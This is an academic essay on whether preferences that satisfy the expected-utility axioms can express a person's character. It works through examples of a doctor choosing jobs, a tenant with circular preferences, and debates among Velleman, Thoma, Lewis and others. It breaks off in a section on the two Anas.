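# Can formally coherent preferences be intelligible as expressions of a person's character?

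## What makes preferences coherent, and what makes them express a character?

Expected-utility theory is the standard formal account of how a rational person ranks options whose results depend on chance. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, its utility, which represents its worth to her. She ranks options by their expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. Economists use the theory to explain why people buy insurance, and many philosophers treat it as an account of practical rationality. The theory rests on a few formal rules, and a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey them has a utility function. Whether such a person also makes sense as a person, with cares and traits that others can recognise, is a further question that moral philosophers and psychologists study alongside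 decision theorists.

The averaging began with money in 1654, when Blaise Pascal, writing to Pierre Fermat about how to split the stakes of an unfinished game, proposed giving each player the average payout of his position. According to Buchak's *Decision Theory*, the next step came in 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the satisfaction that money brings, which he took to grow more slowly as a person gets richer. That would explain why most people prefer a sure $100 to a coin toss between $50 and $150, but it left open how to measure satisfaction. Until the early twentieth century, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, most writers took utility to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain. Then Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" objected that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. If someone chooses tea over coffee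 and coffee over milk, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Frank Ramsey found a way around the objection in 1926 by also looking at preferences between gambles, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of his method in 1944.

### The axioms and the theorem

A preference is a person's comparative evaluation of two options, all things considered. (Some economists mean less by the word, only a disposition to choose one thing over another.) A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability; an outcome for certain counts as a lottery with one prize. Write A ≽ B when the person finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B when she prefers A, and A ∼ B when she finds the two equally good. Write pA + (1 − p)B for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's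 *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions as four axioms, which come to this:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. She has a view about every pair.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the one in between.
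- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same thing into both sides never changes the verdict.

The "exactly when" in the last axiom matters. Someone might prefer getting one particular outcome for certain to every other lottery, and be indifferent among all the others. Her preferences satisfy a version of independence that runs only from left to right, but no utility function represents them.

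How demanding completeness is depends on what a preference is. If it is a disposition to choose, completeness is almost always satisfied, since a person who has to choose will choose something. If it is an evaluation, she may not have one for every pair of options. The Stanford entry gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Continuity rules out outcomes of infinite weight. Many people would accept a tiny chance of death by crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though they feel that no gamble with their life is worth $10.

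Independence is the axiom that people most famously break, in a case that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In one version, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. But the second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 replaced by a 66% chance of nothing in both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the sure $2,400 to prefer the 34% chance of $2,400 as well. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money yields both preferences.

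Preferences over lotteries are coherent when they satisfy all four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that they do so if and only if there is a utility function u with the following property. Define the expected utility of a lottery L, which yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, as

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Then for any two lotteries, L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, so the only other functions that work are those of the form a·u + b, with a positive and b any number. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. Anyone who satisfies the axioms has such a function, even if she has never thought about her life in numbers. The theorem also holds in reverse. If you assign any numbers to the outcomes and rank lotteries by their averages, the resulting preferences are coherent. Someone who breaks even one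 axiom therefore has no such function.

### Ana's three numbers

Ana has just finished her medical training and has three jobs in view. She ranks a village practice (V) above a research post (R), and the research post above a city clinic (C). The zero and the unit are free, so set u(V) = 1 and u(C) = 0. To find u(R), offer her the research post for certain against a lottery between the other two. If the lottery gives a 95% chance of the village, she takes the lottery; if it gives 20%, she takes the research post. By continuity there is a point where she finds them equally good, and for Ana it is 70%. The research post must then have the same expected utility as that lottery, so

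u(R) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

We could as well have assigned 1 to the clinic and 5 to the village, which would put the research post at 3.8. On either scale, the research post is seven tenths of the way from the clinic to the village. Only that proportion is a fact about Ana, because we chose the numbers for the clinic and the village arbitrarily.

This one measured number determines Ana's preferences over every lottery on the three jobs, because a lottery's expected utility equals its chance of the village plus 0.7 times its chance of the research post. An even chance of the research post or the clinic has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, while a 30% chance of the village and a 70% chance of the clinic has an expected utility of 0.30. So Ana must prefer the first lottery, though nobody asked her about it and it offers no chance of the job she likes best.

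The same preference follows from the axioms without using utilities. Ana finds R and 0.7V + 0.3C equally good. By independence, swapping one for the other inside a coin toss makes no difference, so 0.5R + 0.5C is as good to her as a coin toss between the clinic and that 70% lottery. This second coin toss gives her the village with probability 0.35 and the clinic with probability 0.65. It differs from the 30% lottery in only 5 chances in 100, where it gives her the village instead of the clinic. Ana prefers the village to the clinic, so by independence she prefers the 35% lottery to the 30% lottery, and by transitivity she prefers the original coin toss to the 30% lottery too.

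Multiplying out the probabilities assumes that Ana cares about her final chances and not about how many draws it takes to settle them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this assumption as a fifth condition, called reduction of compound lotteries. The Stanford entry treats it as part of the setting in which the four axioms apply. The difference doesn't affect anything below.

### What Ana's friends know

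Her friends would hardly describe her with the numbers 1, 0.7 and 0, which leave out her history and her reasons. They might say that she grew up an hour's drive from the nearest doctor and remembers the waiting. They might add that she likes to treat a grandmother and, years later, the grandson, and that during her months in the clinic she went home bothered that she would never see how some patients' illnesses ended. They could also explain why she ranks the research post highly, because the study follows the same families for ten years and she would at least find out how things went for them.

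An understanding of Ana's character also covers more than her utilities do. Suppose she learns that the village practice moves its doctors on every six months, or that the clinic will give each doctor a permanent list of patients. These are new outcomes, and she would have to answer more questions before we could assign a utility to each. Her friends can guess straight away that the first would dismay her and the second would make her think better of the clinic. They also know things that don't concern choices, such as whom she admires and what she feels guilty about.

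Ben, who trained with Ana, gives the same answers about the three jobs and every lottery over them, so his utilities are also 1, 0.7 and 0. But Ben wants to have nobody above him. The village practice has no boss, the research post has one who is usually away, and the clinic has five. The six-month rule would not trouble him much, and the permanent list of patients would not change how he rates the clinic. Ana and Ben may also feel differently about the jobs, because the utility scale has no fixed zero or unit. Ana could be delighted with the village practice while Ben finds it only the least bad of the three, and their utilities would be the same.

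Ancient philosophers made this point about character traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* recounts how, in Plato's *Laches*, Laches proposes that courage is standing one's ground in battle, and Socrates answers that doing so is sometimes merely foolish. The Greek moralists concluded that a virtue involves motives, aims, concerns and a way of seeing the situation, as well as behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) similarly describes a virtue as a deep-seated disposition "to notice, expect, value, feel, desire, choose, act, and react in certain characteristic ways". A trader who deals fairly only because it is profitable acts like an honest trader but isn't honest. One could tell the difference by watching what he finds funny, whom he hires and what he teaches his children.

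Both of those entries are mainly about good character. For Ana and Ben we need a wider notion, on which a person's character is her lasting pattern of caring, feeling, noticing and choosing, whether or not it is admirable. Ben has a character in this sense as much as Ana does. A preference expresses a person's character when she has it because of that pattern, so that the concern which explains the preference also shows up elsewhere in her life. Many preferences don't meet this condition. If Ana favoured the village this week because she had just quarrelled with the head of the clinic, her preference would be real, but we would learn little about her from it. *A Conception of Personality* offers a method for separating preferences along roughly these lines, into those that are features of a personality and those that are too unstable or have some other explanation.

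Intelligibility is different from coherence, though the two often go together. A preference is intelligible when another person can see what its holder finds good or important in the thing preferred. "I just wanted to" does not explain this. *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?* credits the observation to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that someone who explains an action with those words has not offered a reason for it. Others can find a preference intelligible without agreeing with it. Ana's friends may think she is throwing away a fine research career and still see what draws her to the village. A preference can also be intelligible without revealing anything about a person's character, as when someone prefers to take an aspirin for a headache. For coherent preferences to be intelligible *as* expressions of a character, we must be able to see what the person finds good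 in an option and also recognise her in it.

This assumes that people have lasting patterns to express, which some philosophers doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reviews Gilbert Harman and John Doris's argument, which draws on experiments in social psychology. In one experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% went to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Harman and Doris inferred that most people lack broad traits such as compassion, since compassion should not depend on whether a stranger reacts. Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect. Philpot and colleagues reviewed 219 street-camera recordings of public aggression and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. But about sixteen bystanders were present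 on average, so this rate is weaker evidence about each individual than it seems.

The sceptics still accept narrow traits that hold steady in one kind of situation. Rachana Kamtekar replied to them that conduct which looks erratic from outside may be consistent when judged by the person's own goals and values. If Harman and Doris are right, Ana's friends should probably describe only how she is with patients, but her choice of job could still express that narrower pattern.

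### Existence, meaning and length

Three questions about a person's utility function are easy to confuse: whether she has one, whether its numbers stand for anything in her mind, and whether it can be stated briefly.

The theorem shows that a person has a utility function if and only if her preferences are coherent, given a fixed way of describing the outcomes. The forum post *Morality is not about willpower* claims that one can fit a utility function to anybody's behaviour, as closely as one likes, by adding parameters. The Allais choices show that this is false when outcomes are described as sums of money. It becomes true if we may split one outcome into two whenever the person seems to break a rule, but then we learn nothing about her from the fact that the function exists.

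According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a number in a scientific model always represents a non-numerical fact. For Ana's 0.7, the obvious candidate is that she finds the research post and the 70% lottery equally good. Whether the number also measures something else, such as how strongly she wants the post, is disputed, and the theorem is compatible with either view. The answer may depend on what the theory is used for. José Luis Bermúdez argues that no single understanding of utility, outcomes and choice over time lets the theory do all three of its usual jobs, one of which is explaining decisions, according to a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

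People most often overlook the question of length, meaning how many numbers it takes to specify someone's preferences. Suppose we describe jobs by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the job is rural, has permanent patients, or comes with a boss. There are then 1,024 possible jobs. A coherent person has a utility for each, and after fixing the zero and the unit we still have 1,022 numbers to find. If each feature adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, ten weights are enough to calculate every utility. But the axioms do not require this. The independence axiom applies to mutually exclusive outcomes, such as Ana getting one job or another, and does not restrict how features combine within a single job. She might dislike having a boss in the village but find it a comfort in the city. Her preferences would still be coherent even if all 1,024 utilities were chosen at random.

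A utility function of that kind saves us from listing preferences between lotteries, because the averaging rule produces them. It doesn't summarise the preferences among the jobs themselves, since it has a separate entry for each job and gives no reason for any of them. A compact summary is a description of someone's preferences that is much shorter than a list of them. A utility function can be one but need not be, and so can a description of another kind. For example, "She wants to know how her patients' lives turn out" is ten words long and assigns no numbers, but from it we could infer a good deal about where Ana would place most of the 1,024 jobs, though not whether she puts the research post at 0.7 or 0.6. It is an open question how short a faithful description of a person can be.

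### Three answers in dispute

On one view, coherence helps make a person intelligible, and perhaps we could not understand her at all without it. Thoma's *Decision Theory* describes a tradition that includes Donald Davidson, who held that we can work out what people believe and want from what they do only if we assume that their attitudes fit together rationally. David Lewis showed in 1974 that expected-utility theory captures the constraints Davidson had in mind. Davidson also argued, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what we were measuring, and he thought the same of "preferred to". If Ana told her friends that she preferred the village to the research post, the research post to the clinic and the clinic to the village, they would wonder what she meant.

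Others reach a similar conclusion from the perspective of a person with a life to lead. *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* starts from the fact that life is too short to satisfy most of our preferences without choosing among them, and concludes that each of us has the task of forming a coherent, stable and attractive ordering of aims. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *How We Get Along*, J. David Velleman thinks that someone who aims to make sense to herself does well to make sense to others too. These arguments seem to me stronger for transitivity than for the other axioms. Someone who makes the Allais choices, for example, is easy to understand, because she wants a sure thing when one is available.

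A second camp holds that coherence is neutral about what people value. As Thoma puts it, expected-utility theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but prescribes nothing about the content of anyone's ends. For example, the same three numbers fit both Ana and Ben, though one wants to see lives through and the other wants to be left alone. On this view, coherent preferences can still be senseless, and what makes Ana or Ben intelligible has to be values whose appeal we can grasp without first knowing what either would choose.

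The last answer is that coherence conflicts with the most sensible preferences. Completeness is the most suspect requirement. The Stanford entry on preferences gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she prefers the death of a particular friend or the deaths of two particular acquaintances. Further reflection may never settle the question, and many people would find her harder to understand, or to like, if she had a ready answer and could state the odds at which it would change. Rationalists about action, as *Beyond Rationalism* uses the term, reply that people with such gaps in their preferences could not make sense of their own conduct, because they could report that they did A but never why they did A rather than B. The philosopher Joseph Raz rejects this reasoning. His rejection is understandable, since a person can have a good reason to visit the friend and a good reason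 to visit the acquaintances without having a third reason that ranks the two.

Independence also has awkward cases, and Ana could easily be one. Suppose that, against the calculation above, she prefers the 30% chance of the village to the coin toss between the research post and the clinic. She says she could not bear a draw that gave her no chance of the village. She has broken an axiom, and no utility function over the three jobs fits her, yet her friends understand her at once and would say the choice was just like her. A defender of the axioms can answer that, to Ana, getting the clinic after a chance at the village is a different outcome from getting it without one, and that her preferences are coherent again once we describe the outcomes that way.

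## Why would a person want preferences that a utility function can summarise?

The usual reason for wanting coherent preferences is self-protection. A person whose preferences break the axioms may accept a series of offers, liking each one, and finish with less than she had at the start. The best-known example is the money pump, which Donald Davidson and two colleagues set out in 1955 and which works on circular preferences.

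### Paying to go in a circle

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, imagines a tenant who can choose among three apartments at the same rent. Call her Marta.

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | a garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | a brick wall | 30 minutes |

Marta prefers B to A because the extra space and lovely view outweigh the longer commute. She prefers C to B because C is larger still and closer to work, which outweighs the brick wall. And she prefers A to C because the very short commute and the garden outweigh the lack of space. Each of these preferences is easy to understand.

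Suppose Marta has the lease on A and $1,000 in the bank. A rental agent offers her B in exchange for A, and she accepts. He then offers her C in exchange for B, and she accepts. Finally, he offers her A back in exchange for C and $25. She prefers A to C by more than that, so she pays. She now has the apartment she started with and $975. Forty rounds would take all her savings if her preferences stayed the same as she got poorer.

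*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an online introduction to expected-utility theory, has the same story with pizza toppings and a penny. The customer follows a "dominated strategy", meaning another available strategy would have done strictly better. The argument doesn't support any particular ranking of the toppings, since three toppings allow at least six consistent orderings and any of them would have saved her the penny.

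It seems obvious that Marta has lost something, but it is surprisingly hard to say by what standard. Decision theorists usually judge a person's choices by her preferences among complete outcomes. As Thoma points out, Marta's preferences among the outcomes now look like this:

A ≺ B ≺ C ≺ (A less $25) ≺ A.

Marta does prefer A to A less $25. But if she had refused every offer and kept A, she would have missed B, which she prefers to A. Wherever she stops, she would rather have something else. Someone who already ranks outcomes consistently can call the $25 a waste, because nothing Marta gained along the way makes up for it. Marta, however, reached that point in three steps, each an improvement by her own preferences.

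Davidson and his colleagues thought this was the problem with her preferences. They held that a rational choice is one to which the chooser prefers no alternative, and Marta's preferences make such a choice impossible. Thoma replies that choosing a most preferred option is a sensible rule only for people who have one. Others can use a different rule. Under one that Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1972, a person chooses from the smallest group of options such that she prefers nothing outside the group to anything in it. If Marta were also offered a tiny, windowless fourth apartment with a two-hour commute, this rule would exclude it and let her take any of the other three.

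Schwartz's rule would also let Marta pay $25 for A when she could have it for free. Thoma concludes that no rule based only on preferences among outcomes could forbid this while still permitting C, because Marta prefers paid-for A and C each to one other outcome and likes each less than two others. That conclusion seems too strong. Marta prefers free A both to paid-for A and to C, the only outcome she likes less than paid-for A. There is no outcome that she prefers both to C and to everything she likes less than C. A rule could therefore forbid choosing an option when she prefers some other available option both to it and to everything she likes less than it. This rule would stop her paying for A but still permit all three apartments. It is little help to a defender of transitivity, though, since Marta could follow it and keep her circular preferences.

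Thoma's repair starts from desires for simpler things than complete outcomes, such as money, space or a short commute. When Marta pays $25 and gets back the apartment she had, she frustrates her desire for money and satisfies no other desire. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives a similar case, in which Alice starts with eight apples and one orange, makes three trades at inconsistent rates, and ends with five apples and one orange. This is worse for her, in the article's words, "if apples have any positive value to her at all". Wanting apples is a basic desire of the kind Thoma has in mind.

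So Marta has a reason not to let the agent pump her, but she can avoid this without changing her preferences. Suppose she knows that all three offers are coming. If she takes C, she will go on to pay for A and end up with A and $25 less. She prefers B to that, so she swaps A for B, refuses the other offers, and pays nothing. Thoma thinks the argument gives a reason to drop circular preferences only to people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. She reaches a parallel conclusion about independence, which writers often defend in the same way. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, for example, offers as an "attractive answer" that anyone who breaks one of the axioms will choose badly in some problem with several stages.

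### Velleman's reason

According to Thoma's *Decision Theory*, J. David Velleman argues in "The Story of Rational Action" (1993) that a person has a reason to be an expected-utility maximiser because it makes her more intelligible to herself and to others.

Thoma counts Velleman as a defender of constructivism about utility, the view that utilities only represent preferences and have no separate existence in the mind. On this view, Ana can't follow the advice to maximise expected utility by finding three utilities in her mind and doing the sum. She maximises expected utility by acting on her preferences if they are coherent, and has no utility function to maximise if they aren't. Constructivists therefore often take the advice to mean that people should have coherent preferences. On that reading, Velleman's thesis is that the wish to be intelligible is a reason to have them.

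The thesis also limits what a utility function could add to a person's understanding of herself, since the function can't reveal a hidden quantity of wanting. Thoma introduces the thesis with a point about simplicity: one utility function, with one probability function for how likely the person thinks various events are, describes all her preferences together. Ana would gain a single pattern in which each of her preferences has a place.

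Velleman's other work helps to explain why anyone should care so much about this. According to a 1992 review of *Practical Reflection*, Velleman argues in that book that the central motive in all human behaviour is a desire for self-knowledge, which people satisfy mainly by making the facts fit their beliefs about themselves. Velleman (2020) gives a milder version in *Self to Self*. A person's self-image represents what kind of person he is, and it is partly self-fulfilling. Thinking of himself as shy, or as interested in jazz, can help make him so. The self-image also represents how his characteristics fit together into one personality. If it starts to fall apart because it is incoherent or clashes with his experience, he may say that he no longer knows who he is.

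With this background, a defender could argue for the 1993 thesis as follows:

1. A person wants to understand what she does, and she can bring this about partly by acting and choosing in ways that she can understand.
2. She understands her preferences better when she sees them as parts of one pattern than when she has to take each of them separately.
3. If her preferences are coherent, a utility function gives her such a pattern. If they break any axiom, no utility function represents them.
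4. So her wish to understand herself gives her a reason to have coherent preferences.

This argument has two advantages over the money pump. It needs no rental agent, so it applies even to someone nobody will ever try to exploit. It also covers all four axioms at once.

It also explains why Marta's circle of preferences might bother her. Suppose she tries to work out what a square metre, a minute of commuting and a good view are worth to her. Going from A to B, she gains 30 m² and a better view and loses 55 minutes. Going from B to C, she gains 30 m² and 30 minutes and loses the view. Going from C back to A, she gains 25 minutes and a garden and loses 60 m². If each of these things had a fixed worth to her and all three moves were improvements, their total would be positive. But the total must be zero, because she ends where she began. So no fixed set of weights agrees with all three of her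 explanations, even though each was fine on its own.

The weak point is the move from the second step to the third. Many things can give preferences a pattern, and the self-image that Velleman describes in *Self to Self* is of a personality, including its interests and aspirations. It isn't obvious that someone's personality would become incoherent if her preferences over lotteries violated independence. The thesis as Thoma reports it is also only that maximising expected utility makes a person *more* intelligible and gives her *a* reason, which leaves room for other ways of making sense, including better ones.

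Velleman himself describes another way in a later book, *How We Get Along*. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that people become intelligible most simply and reliably by improvising together honestly, in repeatable "scenarios" they all understand. When a patient sits down, describes a pain and rolls up his sleeve, he and Ana both know what happens next, and neither needs to know the other's utilities.

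### Explaining and compressing

Suppose someone asks Ana why she prefers the coin toss between the research post and the clinic to the 30% chance of the village, and she answers that its expected utility is higher. Her answer explains little, because the calculation relies on her utility of 0.7 for the research post, and we got that number by asking for her preferences about another lottery.

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood distinguishes two views of such numbers. On the realist view, the strength of a preference is a real psychological fact, which a person's ranking may reveal. Ana's answer would then be like explaining the result of a tug-of-war by how hard each side pulled. On the view he calls formalist, a utility function is only a way of modelling or redescribing the ranking. A constructivist has to take the formalist view, in which case Ana has told us that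 this preference fits with her others.

A defender of Velleman can say that this is already a kind of understanding. On its own, Ana's preference is puzzling because she gives up any chance of the job she likes best. It stops being puzzling once we learn how much she values the research post compared with the village. We have derived the odd preference from a more familiar one, and much ordinary explanation works like this. But we still don't know why she values the research post so highly, and the same calculation would explain the same preference equally well in Ben, whose reasons are quite different.

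Ana can still use the numbers to learn something her reasons leave open, such as whether she should expect to give up a sure research post for a 60% chance of the village. A numerical summary can therefore help her understand how much she cares about things, but she has to find out what she cares about in some other way.

A further doubt is whether the formula has to be expected utility. Lyle Zynda, Alan Hájek, and Christopher Meacham with Jonathan Weisberg have each argued that a representation theorem shows only that a coherent person *can* be represented as maximising expected utility. Other representations may fit her too. They are arguing against the claim that the theorem reveals people's real beliefs and desires. Velleman's thesis, on a constructivist reading, needs the representation only to be helpful, so he can accept their point, but he then has to compare expected utility with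 other helpful representations. Lara Buchak, for instance, defends an alternative theory for people who care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as the certainty of winning something. Her formula adds to expected utility a measure of how a person weighs risk, and it can represent many people whose preferences violate independence. If the reason for coherence is that one formula can summarise a person's preferences, these people already have most of that benefit without satisfying independence.

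Completeness causes a different difficulty. Wedgwood notes that a realist can do without it, because the strength of someone's preferences might be measurable even if her ranking has gaps. For a formalist, a person whose ranking has gaps has no unique utility function. Thoma's example is someone who has lived in Germany all her life and has no preference between living in Nebraska and Wyoming. If she made one up, she would fill a gap in the summary, but neither she nor anyone else would understand her better. A defender could ask only that it be possible to extend her preferences to a complete and coherent set. Several utility functions would then fit her, and her self-understanding would be a little vaguer, as it probably is for most people.

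### Making sense without a utility function

People with a ruling passion often have coherent preferences. An amateur astronomer who cares only about how many clear nights he gets, and who always takes the option with the highest expected number, has perfectly coherent preferences. The number of clear nights is his utility function. We understand him through his passion, which also determines his utility function.

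Preferences that come from a role are harder to summarise with a utility function, because people in a role often care how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. Suppose a father has two daughters and one spare concert ticket. He finds it equally good for either daughter to have the ticket, but he would rather toss a coin than choose one of them himself. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either. Anyone who knows him as a father would understand his preference, and would find it stranger if he didn't mind how he decided.

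Even Marta's preferences can be described briefly, since she prefers whichever apartment is better on more of the three counts. B beats A on size and view, C beats B on size and commute, and A beats C on commute and view. This rule predicts all three preferences and would predict her choice between many other pairs of apartments, although no utility function fits her preferences. So preferences can have a compact summary without being coherent. A defender of Velleman can fairly reply that the rule makes Marta predictable but odd. Following it, she would accept three more hours on the train for one more square metre and a slightly better view. We can state the rule and still wonder how anybody could care about commuting but ignore how much longer one commute is than another. So Velleman's reason seems to me a good one for a person with circular preferences like Marta's. If she asked herself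 how much each thing mattered to her, she would probably give up one of the three preferences, and she would know herself better afterwards.

The father is harder to criticise in this way, because a defender of the axioms can redescribe his outcomes, as with Ana's clinic after a lost chance at the village. Thoma discusses a similar case, due to Mark Machina, in which you prefer a trip to Venice to a film about Venice, and the film to being bored at home. Two lotteries have a hundred tickets each, and in both, ninety-nine tickets win the trip. The last ticket gives boredom in the first lottery and the film in the second. Many people prefer the first lottery, which violates independence, because a film about Venice is no fun for someone who has just missed going there. If we count "film after missing Venice" as a different outcome from "film", the violation disappears. In the same way, a daughter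 getting the ticket by a fair toss can count as a different outcome from her getting it because her father picked her.

The defence needs some limit. If Marta could distinguish "A when the alternative is B" from "A when the alternative is C", her preferences would no longer be circular either. Thoma's thesis cites Velleman among the philosophers who have debated whether such redescription can go on indefinitely, and what would be left of the theory if it could. Philip Pettit offers one limit, which is that two outcomes are different only if they differ in some quality that the person cares about, where caring about a quality is not itself a matter of preferences among outcomes. This would help a defender of Velleman, because the father cares about fairness, as he shows in how he cuts a cake, whereas hardly anyone cares whether an apartment was compared with B or with C. But we then have to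 understand a good deal about what the father cares about before we can say whether his preferences are coherent, so we already mostly understand him by the time we can summarise his preferences with a utility function.

Suppose some violation survives every reasonable redescription and makes the person easier to understand. If she wants coherence only for the sake of intelligibility, that aim seems to give her no reason to give the violation up. The best reply is probably that people are poor judges of whether a violation makes them easier to understand. Almost any choice makes sense to the person making it, as each of Marta's did, and she can see that something is wrong only by looking at the whole pattern. This is a reason to be suspicious of such violations, especially when someone can explain the preference only in the moment.

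The argument has less force against a preference that a person would still have next year, for the same reason. Suppose Ana still can't bear a draw without the village in it after we have gone through the arithmetic with her. Velleman's account of the self-image suggests that she could change. If she came to think of herself as someone who looks only at the overall odds, she might in time become that person, and a utility function would then fit her preferences among the three jobs. She would no longer mind losing her last chance at the village, and her friends would have to get used to that. She might have good reasons to change in this way, but becoming easier to summarise doesn't seem to be one of them.

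## Do the numbers in a utility function stand for anything in the mind?

Ana's utility of 0.7 for the research post means that she finds the post exactly as good as a 70% chance of the village practice and a 30% chance of the clinic. A realist about utility thinks the number also measures something in her mind, such as how strongly she wants the post, and that this strength helps to explain her preference. A constructivist thinks no quantity in her mind corresponds to the 0.7.

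The two views differ over what Ana can say when someone asks her to justify a preference. For a constructivist, citing her utilities does little to justify it, since they come from her preferences. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew thinks people can give a better justification. When someone challenges his preferences, he appeals to how much he values the possible results and how likely he thinks they are, and he treats both as real.

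People can also be unsure of their own utilities. Pettigrew imagines someone without children who reads a survey in which 70% of respondents value being a parent highly. This person might reasonably become 70% confident that he would too, unless he learns that the respondents are unlike him in other ways. He looks like he is estimating a quantity that he can't yet observe. A constructivist can reply that he is estimating which preferences he would have if he knew what parenthood was like. That explains his uncertainty, but we may still ask why he would have those preferences, and the natural answer is that he would love being a parent.

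### Explaining Karl, and explaining a cup of tea

Realism is appealing in large part because of how people ordinarily explain each other. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, such as how he moves and what has happened to him, but nothing about his beliefs, his desires or the meaning of his words. Lewis asks which principles connect the physical facts to the rest. One is that we should credit Karl with beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hopes to state this in terms of decision theory, by requiring that Karl's action have the highest expected utility of all his options, given the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him. Another principle is charity, which means taking Karl to want what we think he ought to want, while allowing for differences in his life and training that may, for example,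 have taught him to like raw eel.

Lewis wants only principles that belong to common sense, but he thinks he can still use the mathematics of decision theory because, without its frills, the theory is "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons", set out systematically. Most people already know, for instance, that someone who gives up a lot for a small chance of a prize must want the prize badly. For Lewis, a person's beliefs and desires are whatever states more or less fit the principles. So if Karl fits them, his desires really have strengths, although the zero and unit we use to measure them are arbitrary.

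This programme is controversial. Hattiangadi and Stefansson argue that anyone who defends it with the existing representation theorems has three options, each of which makes it impossible to interpret someone like Karl. But Lewis can also use the principle of charity, so he doesn't have to base the whole interpretation on the pattern of Karl's choices.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, accepts that people explain each other's choices by their beliefs and desires, but argues that the preferences in decision theory explain choices much less directly. She describes drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, though both were available each day. Her flatmate can easily explain this by saying that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day.

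If the flatmate models this with only the outcomes "coffee" and "tea", his model has her preferring each to the other. To make her preferences consistent, he has to describe the outcomes in more detail, including the caffeine, the meeting, and probably also whether she is late, how much milk is left and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker. In his model, she then has preferences between long descriptions of particular mornings, whereas his explanation relied on two simple wants that apply to many mornings.

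Thoma tests the detailed preferences on their own by imagining a child who swaps one mythical-creature card for another. If we ask the child why and she answers "because I preferred it", we assume she is making fun of us. A full description of both cards wouldn't help. For any feature of the new card, we still wouldn't know whether she chose the card because of that feature or in spite of it.

Thoma concludes that decision theorists should use "preference" to mean only a pattern of actual and possible choices. If we see from the pattern that someone avoids caffeine before meetings, we can infer the simple want that explains it. Thoma adds that a sleepy person can make coffee for a good reason without forming an attitude to the whole situation, so we shouldn't assume that people have such attitudes whenever the model fits their choices.

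That last point has less force for Ana, who has spent weeks comparing whole jobs, but the point about explanation applies to her fully. Suppose realism about utility is true and 0.7 measures how strongly she wants the research post as a whole. We still wouldn't know whether she wants it because the study lasts ten years or in spite of that. Her friends do know, and this is most of what makes her preference intelligible to them. So even if realism is true, the number leaves out much of what we need to understand Ana.

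A constructivist may answer that decision theory has a different purpose. James Dreier, whom Thoma names alongside Velleman as a constructivist, hopes to use it as a theory of practical rationality. He is attracted to the view of David Hume's followers that reason cannot determine what a person should care about in the first place. If they are right, there can still be rational requirements on how a person's preferences fit together, and the axioms are a theory of those requirements. Dreier therefore thinks that decision theory must play a very large part in a Humean account of rationality. Ana's preferences could be rational or irrational as a set even if her utilities measured no quantity in her mind.

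Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, identify a drawback of this approach. For a constructivist, the advice to maximise expected utility amounts to the advice to have coherent preferences, and the theorem can't support that advice because it assumes coherent preferences. Humeans can accept this, but they have to defend each axiom on its own merits. They also have to explain to someone like Marta, whose preferences among apartments form a circle, what is wrong with that in terms of things she already cares about.

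### The two Anas

Meacham and Weisberg mainly object to reading people's beliefs and desires directly off the theorem. They note that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes has coherent preferences and then suffers a blow to the head. The blow gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy, Moriarty, but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still prefers the course of action that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, though they no longer describe his desires.

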